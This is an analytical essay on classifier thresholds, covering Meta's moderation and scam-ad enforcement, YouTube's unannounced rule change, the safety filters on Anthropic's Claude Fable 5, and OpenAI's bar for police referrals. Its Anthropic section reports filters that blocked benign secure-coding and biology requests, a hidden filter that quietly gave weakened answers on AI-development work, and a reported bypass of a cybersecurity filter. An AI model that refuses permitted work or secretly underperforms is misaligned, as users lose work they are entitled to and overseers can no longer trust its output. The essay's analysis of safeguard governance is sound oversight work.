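Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta was removing millions of items a day, so that would mean hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day.

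The announcement also came as Republicans were accusing social media companies of suppressing conservative views. EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that its automated systems had made mistakes, some of which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content. EFF hoped Meta would ease its restrictions everywhere, not only on politically contentious American topics. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* called the announcement a tacit admission that Meta's AI could not handle nuanced moderation at scale. If so, raising the threshold was, regardless of the politics, a sensible response to a weak classifier.

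### What happened to errors and harmful posts

Meta says it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. These figures count mistakes, which a company can reduce simply by removing less content. If it cuts removals from 100 to 50 and 15% of them are still mistakes, it halves its mistakes without judging posts any more accurately. Meta did remove less content in many categories after the change.

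Precision is more informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. The December 2024 estimate implied 80% to 90%, so precision has probably improved. However, that estimate left out large spam attacks and may not be comparable.

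Meta measures harmful content by prevalence, the share of all views that go to content breaking its rules. Prevalence changed little in most categories but increased considerably for graphic violence on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its work to reduce mistakes |
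| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for reviewers, which affected measurement |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported figure roughly tripled in a year and a half. Actual exposure may have grown by less, because the measurement methods were new. But Meta attributed part of the early increase to its effort to make fewer mistakes, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the drop in late 2025 to changes in detection. The higher thresholds probably let more graphic violence through, as Zuckerberg had said they would.

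Prevalence can also hide harm to a small group. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study of comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after the change. Targeted hate rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900. These increases are huge for the lawmakers but would barely change prevalence across billions of views. The counts don't prove that Meta's policy was responsible, since a more heated political year could also have increased abuse. A comparison with a platform that kept its old rules would help separate the two explanations.

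### YouTube's unannounced change

YouTube raised its threshold for removing videos a few weeks before Meta did, but told only its moderators. Previously, moderators removed a video in the "public interest" if a quarter of it broke the rules. From December 18, 2024, they could leave it up if as much as half of it did. The New York Times saw the training material and reported the change six months later, in an article that also appeared in The Star as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025).

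People apply this threshold, and it is a share of the video rather than a classifier's score, but it works the same way. Because it is a share, longer videos can contain more forbidden material. A three-hour political podcast could contain 90 minutes of it, up from 45.

YouTube's definition of public interest may have mattered more than the numerical limit. It covered discussion of elections, race, gender, sexuality, abortion, immigration, censorship and other issues. Moderators left up two videos that were used as training examples. One, a 43-minute video about cabinet appointments, contained a slur against a transgender person. In the other, which lasted more than three hours, a commentator imagined South Korea's former president in a guillotine. By length alone, both would easily have met the old limit of a quarter, so they stayed online because YouTube treated them as being in the public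 interest.

YouTube had reason to widen the exception because, during the pandemic, it had removed recordings of local council meetings in which someone made false medical claims, leaving residents less able to see what their representatives were doing. A spokesperson, Nicole Bell, told the Times that the company updates its guidance as public debate changes. The Times also reported that YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. That figure doesn't show how many videos stayed up because of the new exception, since total removals can rise while moderators leave up more political videos.

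Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, suspected a financial motive. He told the Times that looser rules save social media companies money on moderation and keep more content online to attract users. The training material doesn't show whether cost influenced YouTube's decision. There is much better evidence of a financial motive in Meta's advertising business.

### The 95% rule for suspected scammers

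In November 2025 Reuters described internal documents showing that Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. When the software was less certain, Meta charged likely scammers more to win its advertising auctions. The article is collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

If the software's estimates are accurate, a 95% threshold implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster keep advertising. Nine out of ten advertisers scored at 90% would be frauds, and all ten could keep advertising. A ban is more serious than losing one comment because it can cut off a legitimate business from its customers. Still, Meta took far more care to avoid wronging advertisers than to avoid wronging Palestinian commenters.

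As a middle option between banning advertisers it suspected of running scams and doing nothing, Meta charged them higher prices, which it called "penalty bids". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the aim was to make these advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. According to documents Reuters obtained, the extra charges offset some of the revenue lost from selling fewer scam ads.

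Meta had a financial reason to keep the threshold high, because even a correct ban loses a paying customer. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million in the first half of that year. This limit, like an alert cap measured in dollars, also counted revenue lost from legitimate ads blocked by mistake, so each error reduced the amount the team could forgo to act against real scammers.

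According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a "higher legal risk", and $135 million is about 4% of that. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give this some support. It planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would be difficult under a hard 0.15% limit unless legitimate advertisers bought most of the freed ad space. But the manager responsible had written, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

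Meta's rules outside the classifier protected advertisers too. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud eight times before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders stayed on the platform with more than 500 strikes. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke its written policies. The rest violated only their "spirit", so even a perfect classifier trained on those policies would have let them through.

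Meta's experience in China is the best evidence that enforcement mattered. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to 16%. A document linked the decision to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Stone said the team was always temporary. He also said Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. In May 2025, when an employee asked whether Meta would punish the Chinese partners behind a new spike in violations, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high."

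Meta says the documents give a selective view and that its 10.1% estimate included many legitimate ads. Stone also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. The company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, but nobody can calculate its recall from that number without knowing how many it missed.

### Making missed scams expensive

In the documents, Meta compared the cost of enforcement with the likely fines. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, much less than it earned from the ads. Taiwan changed that calculation by requiring Meta to verify every advertiser's identity and threatening a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff worked out that the fines could exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

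Taiwan's government says investment scam ads then fell by 96%. The government had also built its own detection system and a reporting portal, so verification doesn't account for the whole drop, and in Meta's tests, verification in such markets cut scam ads by up to 29%. When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its system showed their ads more often in other countries. This moved some of the harm abroad, and Meta recovered much of the revenue.

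After the Reuters reports, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and California's Santa Clara County sued in May 2026. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the Reuters report behind the county's suit "distorts our motives". On October 22, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue over the scam ads. It wants Meta to give up its profits from them and accept a court-appointed monitor, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026).

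The largest potential penalty is in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, says Meta failed to properly assess the risk of scam ads or act effectively against them. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion, the maximum would be more than $12 billion, far above the $1 billion Meta had expected. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can still contest them.

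The Commission suggests verifying advertisers, making scams easier to report and training reviewers better. It doesn't propose a maximum error rate or a new threshold for bans. Meta would therefore still set the threshold, but a large enough fine would give the company a reason to lower it.

### Who could challenge the changes

| Setting | Who ordered it | Did the company announce it? | End date | Who could challenge it |
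|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's lower thresholds, October 2023 | Meta managers | It announced temporary measures, but the regional figures came from the press | "Temporary", but no known date | Users whose posts disappeared, and the Oversight Board in selected cases |
| YouTube's half-video limit, December 2024 | Trust and safety officials | No | None known | Moderators could take doubtful videos to their superiors |
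| Meta's higher thresholds, January 2025 | Zuckerberg | Yes, but without figures | None | Users could report individual posts |
| Meta's 95% rule and revenue limit for scam ads | Managers, with Zuckerberg involved in the wider strategy | No | None known | Regulators and courts, mostly after the leak |

Meta's 2025 announcement let outsiders compare its error and prevalence figures before and after a known date, but they can't do this for YouTube's change, which stayed secret for six months. YouTube did add public-interest content to the exceptions in its published rules in December 2025 (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*). The published examples, such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches, are much narrower than the list of subjects in the training material.

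The 2023 change was the only one Meta called temporary, and an expiry date would have forced managers to justify keeping it. It was also the easiest for the people it harmed to notice, because users can see that a post is gone. Someone who loses money to a scam ad cannot know that Meta scored the advertiser at 90% and let the ad run.

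## AI safety filters under complaints, incidents and government orders

Users usually notice at once when a safety filter blocks a request, and paying customers can take that request to a competitor. Their complaints push companies to flag less, while a publicized misuse or a government order pushes them to flag more. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic both tightened and loosened its filters for Claude Fable 5 within two months. After a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lowered its bar for reporting users to the police.

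### How a filter handles a request

Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, but an unusual prompt can sometimes get around that training. Anthropic therefore runs separate, smaller classifiers alongside Fable 5. They flag requests for help with potentially harmful tasks and model output that looks harmful. Anthropic also searches past use for patterns of misuse, so if someone gets past one defense, another may still catch them.

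When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse to answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic calls the second option a fallback and uses it for most flagged requests to Fable 5. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered these requests, and users saw a notice about the switch.

A company that sends flagged requests to a weaker model has good reason to flag more of them than one that refuses outright, because wrongly flagging a harmless request does less harm. Suppose that missing a dangerous request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A filter that refuses should then flag anything with at least a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If an answer from the weaker model spares an innocent user four-fifths of the harm of a refusal, the cut-off falls to 0.02%.

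Sending flagged requests to a weaker model works only if that model can't provide the dangerous help itself. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Innocent users probably lost less from each flag, but the change also made safety depend on what Opus 5 could do. An auditor who checked only the classifier would miss this.

### Four categories of cybersecurity use

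After Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a detailed definition of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. Much of the difficulty in deciding what to block comes from "dual-use" work, which helps both attackers and defenders. For example, security professionals break into their clients' systems with permission and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

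| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
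| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, and count any block as a likely false positive |

The low-risk row contains most of the safety margin, which Anthropic can widen or narrow without changing any of the four definitions.

Part of the definition can also shift without any action by Anthropic. A request to find a software flaw is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find that flaw, and low-risk if they can. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests should move from high-risk to low-risk. This is sensible, because withholding what an attacker can get elsewhere achieves little. But if every company adopted the same rule, one careless release would give all of them a reason to allow more.

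Anthropic says it may also add items to the prohibited list or remove them. But because the list is published, a customer whose debugging request triggers a fallback can at least show that the filter has departed from its stated purpose.

### Complaints at launch and a hidden filter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and only a small group of trusted partners had access to it. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It knew that the wide safety margin would frustrate people.

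Security researchers complained almost immediately. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said that even asking the model to "write secure code" set off the filter, SC Media reported. Anthropic later listed secure coding as a benign use.

The company's early data showed no fallback to the weaker model in more than 95% of sessions, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That average over all users hid the filter's effect on people who asked Fable 5 about biology. They got the weaker model almost every time, which made Fable 5 nearly useless to them.

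Another filter covered requests related to developing advanced AI models. Instead of switching to Opus, it made Fable 5's own answers less effective. Fortune (2026) explained that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic had disclosed the filter in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

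After two days of protest, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the filter visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible filter to find its limits, so it has to be robust and takes time to build. The company said a hidden filter can be narrower and produce very few false positives, which let it release the model sooner.

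If that reasoning is right, making the filter visible should have increased the number of harmless requests it flagged. Anthropic published no new traffic estimate with the change, though it told Fortune (2026) that its restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work". Visibility was probably still worth some extra false flags, because users can complain only about flags they know of. A hidden filter can flag far too many harmless requests for a long time without anyone outside the company noticing.

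The restriction itself remained after the protest. Anthropic told Fortune that its terms forbid using the model to build competing AI systems and that it did not want foreign adversaries to erode America's lead in AI chips and software. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the whole category. A filter meant to protect national security may need a different threshold from one meant to hold back competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose determined this threshold.

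### Withdrawal and a stricter filter

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic said the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work.

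Anthropic then trained a new classifier while working closely with the government, which lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The company says the new classifier blocks the targeted behavior in over 99% of cases. It also acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase.

Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days. A company in that position will accept many false flags to get its product back, and most customers would rather have an oversensitive model than none. But if the exposed work was as harmless as Anthropic maintains, the public had little to gain from a lower flagging threshold. The difference was that a missed detection would now do Anthropic far more damage.

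The government may have judged the danger differently. It could also reasonably worry that a filter that failed once on something harmless would later fail on something worse. But its testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to say how much safety the new ones added along with the extra false flags.

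Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a common scale for rating ways around a filter. Anthropic published an early version with four criteria:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could find it

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4. If the technique gives an attacker nothing new, the level is 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it, which makes it harder for a company to play down a flaw in its own product.

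The scale could reduce pressure from both sides, because everyone would have agreed in advance how serious a finding must be to justify an urgent change. Much depends on who does the scoring, since a company that wants to keep its model on sale has an interest in finding that an attacker gained nothing.

### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic raised the threshold for blocking biology requests. It had launched the model with nearly all of them blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. It argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a broad filter would frustrate legitimate users, who could still get answers from another model.

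Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that this means Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

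Harmful requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because legitimate research can involve dangerous materials. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning harm can present a dangerous task as this kind of research.

Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests and the new one flags 150 of them. If none of the other 850 was dangerous or dual-use, at most 15% of the original flags were correct. In that case, the launch filter was extremely imprecise, as Anthropic intended, and the update helped many people without reducing safety.

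But if even a few of the 850 were dangerous, the update may have been a mistake. Suppose helping someone build a biological weapon is a million times as bad as sending a harmless question to a weaker model. Then the update is justified only if fewer than about one in a million of the newly allowed requests is dangerous.

Reading a sample of ordinary requests can't establish a rate that low. If staff read 3,000 newly allowed requests and found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one in 1,000. A fraud office can learn a lot by checking a few hundred claims below its cut-off, but a company guarding against a very rare and catastrophic harm needs experts to write dangerous requests, including well-disguised ones, and count how many get past the filter.

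Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Its announcement gives no miss rate, and "generally" could mean the classifier misses one dangerous request in ten or one in 10,000. The safety margin existed to catch harmful requests that look harmless, so narrowing it should let a few more through unless the classifier has become accurate enough to compensate. Anthropic says the classifier is now better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Running the old and new classifiers on the same set of dangerous requests would show whether it has improved enough. Publishing the two miss rates would reveal little to attackers, who still would not know which requests get through.

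At the end of June, when the government was worried about misses, Anthropic published a catch rate for its new cybersecurity classifier but didn't say how many more false positives it produced. In August, when users were frustrated by false positives, the company reported how much fallbacks had decreased but gave no miss rate. Both announcements left out the figure readers needed to judge the change's drawbacks.

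### Commercial pressure and access tiers

On September 1, Anthropic announced that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It said it had improved its safeguards, meaning that users would be less likely to trigger them. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major criticism among developers.

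Complaints of that kind threaten revenue, which pushes a company to raise the threshold for blocking, but they don't prove that Anthropic gave in. It had told Axios in June that it was starting out cautious and would refine the filters over time, so the later changes went in the direction it had already announced. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the complaints made it move faster or further than it otherwise would have.

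On October 6, Anthropic expanded a program that lets security professionals it has verified use some of its models with less blocking. The program had offered a single level of access, and Anthropic introduced three tiers, beginning with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. People on the free plan can't join. A similar program for life scientists offers looser biology filters.

Verifying users is a better response to dual-use requests than setting one compromise threshold for everybody, because an attacker and a defender may type the same words. Suppose one in 1,000 members of the public who ask for help with an exploit intends harm, but only one in 100,000 verified professionals does. Under the signal-detection rule, the evidence in the request should then be about 100 times as strong to flag a professional as to flag a member of the public.

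Deciding whom to verify also requires a threshold. If Anthropic sets it too low, an attacker with a plausible employer gets a much weaker filter, while setting it too high leaves independent researchers and students with legitimate work on the public version. Stolen accounts are another risk, since the thief gets the verified user's access.

Anthropic kept this approach for the 5.2 generation, released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company provides the model to vetted organizations because its abilities in cybersecurity and biology could do harm as well as good. Security teams can apply for its advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and life scientists can apply through a separate program. Staff who review applications therefore make more of the decisions about who gets past the filters, and the classifier makes fewer.

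### OpenAI's bar for calling the police

People, rather than software, apply OpenAI's most contested threshold, which is the one for reporting a user to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process. Classifiers and other automated tools flag a conversation or account, and trained staff read it in context. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for further investigation. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

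A user can be banned for conduct that falls short of the threshold for a police referral. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026, after the shooting, the company described more flexible referral criteria in a letter to the Canadian government. Families of victims have sued, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

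Under OpenAI's earlier rule, as Gizmodo summarized it, a reviewer could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. The April version still requires an imminent and credible risk, but it adds that a user may pose one without mentioning a target, a weapon or a time. This lets reviewers report users on less explicit evidence. Few people planning an attack will describe all three details to a chatbot, so a rule requiring them would miss many dangerous users.

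The argument for a high bar for reporting users to the police is that attackers are extremely rare. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A process that catches half of them and wrongly reports only one in a million of the other users would send the police 50 correct reports and about 1,000 wrong ones. Someone who loses an account by mistake can appeal to OpenAI, but an appeal can't undo the harm if a mistaken report sends armed officers to an innocent person's home.

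On October 30, OpenAI reported in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the post gives no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Without a baseline, the number doesn't show whether the new criteria raised or lowered referrals.

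OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators had less context than the OpenAI reviewers who judged him dangerous.

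The October post also announced that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end conversations that show signs of a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the accounts of people for whom this happens repeatedly. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". A historian will get the same restricted answer as an admirer of the attackers. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to guess what a user intends, but it will inevitably restrict some legitimate requests.

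ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers even if nothing in the chat suggests violence. OpenAI uses another classifier to estimate who is under 18, so an error can put an adult behind the stricter filter. Adults can prove their age to a verification company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often such errors happen or defined the "warning signs" that will make ChatGPT more cautious.

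OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, with the first covering the second half of 2026. It has promised relevant data but has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of chats it ends. To judge the threshold for referring cases to police, outsiders would need to know how many cases staff escalated each quarter, how many they reported and what the police found. They would also need information about cases that fell just below the threshold, as the Tumbler Ridge account did.

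### Who approves a change

The safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly set capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model needs stronger protection. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model must therefore have stronger safeguards, but that judgment doesn't determine the score at which a filter should block a request.

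The 2025 versions of the frameworks assign the main decisions to senior people. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google DeepMind's framework refers to corporate governance bodies. These rules cover whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. They don't name anyone who must approve a later change to a classifier's cut-off or its definition of harm.

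At Anthropic, the Safeguards team does much of the everyday work. Anthropic says the team designs the usage policy, influences how the company trains its models, tests for harmful outputs and enforces the rules in real time. Its staff probably understand better than anyone else what a change to the filter will do. But when one team does all of this, someone outside it should approve any change that lets more requests through. Neither the June nor the August announcement names the person who approved the new setting.

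The US government has gained some influence over these decisions. In June, Anthropic promised to give officials access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to share any new safeguards it builds in response to a serious bypass, so that they can be tested independently. Neither promise clearly covers a decision to loosen the filter on a model already on sale. Government testers examined the stricter classifier before Fable 5 came back in July. The August announcement mentions outside experts who commented on the new biology rules, but it does not mention a government test of the retrained classifier.

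## Approving and recording a change

Anyone with access to a classifier's settings can usually change its threshold in a minute. A change procedure requires that person to explain the change first, get someone else's agreement and report the results later. Banks and software companies already have such procedures, but mainly to catch faulty updates. Lowering a fraud threshold can cause no technical faults and still put thousands more honest people under investigation, so the usual procedure needs additions.

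### The steps in order

1. The person who wants the change writes down the exact new setting and the reason for it.
2. An engineer forecasts the effects by running the old and new settings on the same recent cases.
3. Someone who does not gain from the change approves it, refuses it or asks for a different setting.
4. The organization tries the new setting on a limited share of cases.
5. The old setting returns on a fixed date unless the approver renews the new one.
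6. A reviewer compares the results with the forecast.
7. Staff roll the change back, at any point, if the results cross a limit that the approver set in advance.

Most of this is ordinary practice. SAMA's *System Change Governance*, from the Saudi central bank's rules for financial firms, covers approval, impact assessment, testing, roll-out and rollback. It doesn't list an expiry date, probably because software repairs are meant to last, but one is useful when someone lowers a threshold for a temporary reason.

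Ordinary change control is also a poor guide to who should approve a change. A paper from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, reproduces guidance that gives an application's users the main responsibility for authorizing changes. Another SAMA rule requires approval from the business owner, the cybersecurity team and a change board. Users are good judges of whether an update does what they need, but the users of a classifier are often the people under pressure, such as detectives who want leads or fraud managers with a savings target.

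The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a more suitable approver. It calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. Besides being independent of the fraud team, the approver should answer for both missed fraud and wrongful accusations, or for neither. An ombudsman who hears only from wrongly accused claimants will tend to refuse too many changes, and a finance director will tend to approve too many.

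### Which changes need approval

If a rule covers only the cut-off, people may change something else instead, so it is safer to judge a change by its effect on flags. The organization keeps several thousand recent cases and runs them through the system before and after any change. If the flags differ by more than a small agreed margin, overall or for any group of people, the change needs approval. The same test applies to a new cut-off, a new definition, a retrained model, a tighter alert cap, and a new suppression rule. An engineer who resets the threshold after an update only to restore an error rate that the approver has already accepted can log the change without new approval.

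Some changes would pass this test and still matter. For example, stopping a claimant's payments before an inquiry, or halving the time reviewers spend on each flag, doesn't change the flags. These changes should always need approval, and so should suspending a rule, even if the suspension is described as temporary.

Changes can also come from another system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the ratings to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first program's vendor recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarms may then perform worse, although nobody has changed the second program. The hospital would catch this only by running its test cases through both programs in sequence.

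A change procedure won't catch a setting that becomes wrong because it was left alone, such as an alert cap that stays at 500 while the bank doubles in size. Long-standing settings therefore need to expire too, perhaps after a year.

### A completed change record

The payment-industry software standard that Securitm reproduces requires companies to record who wrote and who authorized each change, the justification for it, and its effect on security. A threshold change also needs a forecast of errors and a statement of how serious each kind is.

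Suppose the office in the earlier claims example receives 100,000 claims a year and wants to move from setting A to setting B. Organized gangs have raised the average loss per missed fraud from £3,000 to £12,000. The office still puts the staff time for each inquiry at £150 and the harm to an honest claimant at £250, so a missed fraud is now about 30 times as bad as a false flag, up from about seven. The scores, dates and group figures in this record are also invented.

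| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Cut-off from 0.70 (setting A) to 0.45 (setting B), which lowers the bar |
| Versions | Fraud model 3.2 and category definition 7, both unchanged |
| Requester | Head of fraud operations, who has a savings target |
| Reason | Average loss from a missed fraud has risen to £12,000 |
| Forecast per 100,000 claims | Flags rise from 800 to 3,000, and frauds caught from 600 to 800 |
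| Marginal precision | 200 of the 2,200 added flags, or 9% |
| Honest claimants flagged | From 0.2% to 2.2% overall, and from 0.3% to 4% of the self-employed |
| Value judgment | A missed fraud is 30 times as bad as a false flag |
| Alternative | A middle setting with 1,500 flags and 740 frauds caught; going on to B is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 24 |
| Approver | Chief legal officer, who has no savings target and does not manage investigators |
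| Trial | A random half of new claims, February 1 to July 31, 2027 |
| Expiry | Setting A returns on August 1 unless the approver renews B |
| Early rollback | Fewer than 7 frauds among the first 200 added flags investigated |
| Review | October 29, when most inquiries should be over |
| Result | Blank until the review |

The record commits the office to claims that can turn out to be false. If the true average loss is below £9,750, the ratio falls below 24 and the middle setting is better than B. The ratio should also be based on the loss from only the extra frauds that B flags, which may be smaller than the overall average if the gangs' largest claims already score above 0.70. The reviewer should check that loss first.

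The rollback limit follows from the office's value judgment about how many false flags to accept for each fraud found. If six of the 200 added flags were frauds, the other 194 would be false. That is about 32 false flags for each fraud, which is more than the office has said it will accept.

The trial has to be fairly large to be useful. Trying B on a tenth of claims for three months would add about 55 flags. Finding five frauds among them would be consistent with a true fraud rate anywhere from about 3% to 20%. The trial in the record adds about 550 flags, and finding 50 frauds among those would narrow the range to roughly 7% to 12%. The larger trial would also put about 500 more honest people under investigation. The office can reduce that harm by first running B silently, with staff studying a sample of the added claims without contacting anyone or delaying a payment.

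### Making the log trustworthy

A log is most useful when somebody has a reason to alter it. U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer deleted references to the bank's alert caps from a draft presentation. Append-only storage lets staff add entries but not edit or delete them. A common way to detect edits is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone edits an old entry, the codes from that point on no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the organization should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor.

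The log also has to identify the exact model and definition in use, because a cut-off means little without them. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, recommends giving each dataset a unique identifier and each training run a number that lets engineers reconstruct how they made the model. The office should keep old versions of its written definition and labeling instructions in the same way. A reviewer can then run last year's claims through both last year's system and this year's.

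Outside reviewers need access to the system as well as the approval forms. TIBCO's *AI6 Change Standards and Procedures*, a software company's compliance manual, tells reviewers to sample regular and emergency changes from the audit log and trace each one back to its approval. A reviewer who started from the approvals would miss any change that nobody approved.

Some failures leave no trace in even a complete log. Most systems record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible, poor delegation or weak human oversight. If a log shows that an officer approved a target after 20 seconds, that is strong evidence of an inadequate review, but a five-minute gap doesn't show whether the officer read the file. The log also won't include frauds that the system never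 flagged, or a superior shouting for more targets unless somebody writes that down.

### What existing rules require

Five sets of rules come close to covering threshold changes, but none requires the whole procedure.

| Rules | Legal force | Does moving a cut-off alone trigger them? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on bank models | Advice | No, though a bank may choose to validate the change |
| New York's Part 504 | Binding on banks and other firms that the state regulates | Yes, for documentation and review |
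| FDA change control plans | Optional plans under binding rules for medical devices | Yes, if the effect is significant and no authorized plan covers it |
| EU AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Unsettled |
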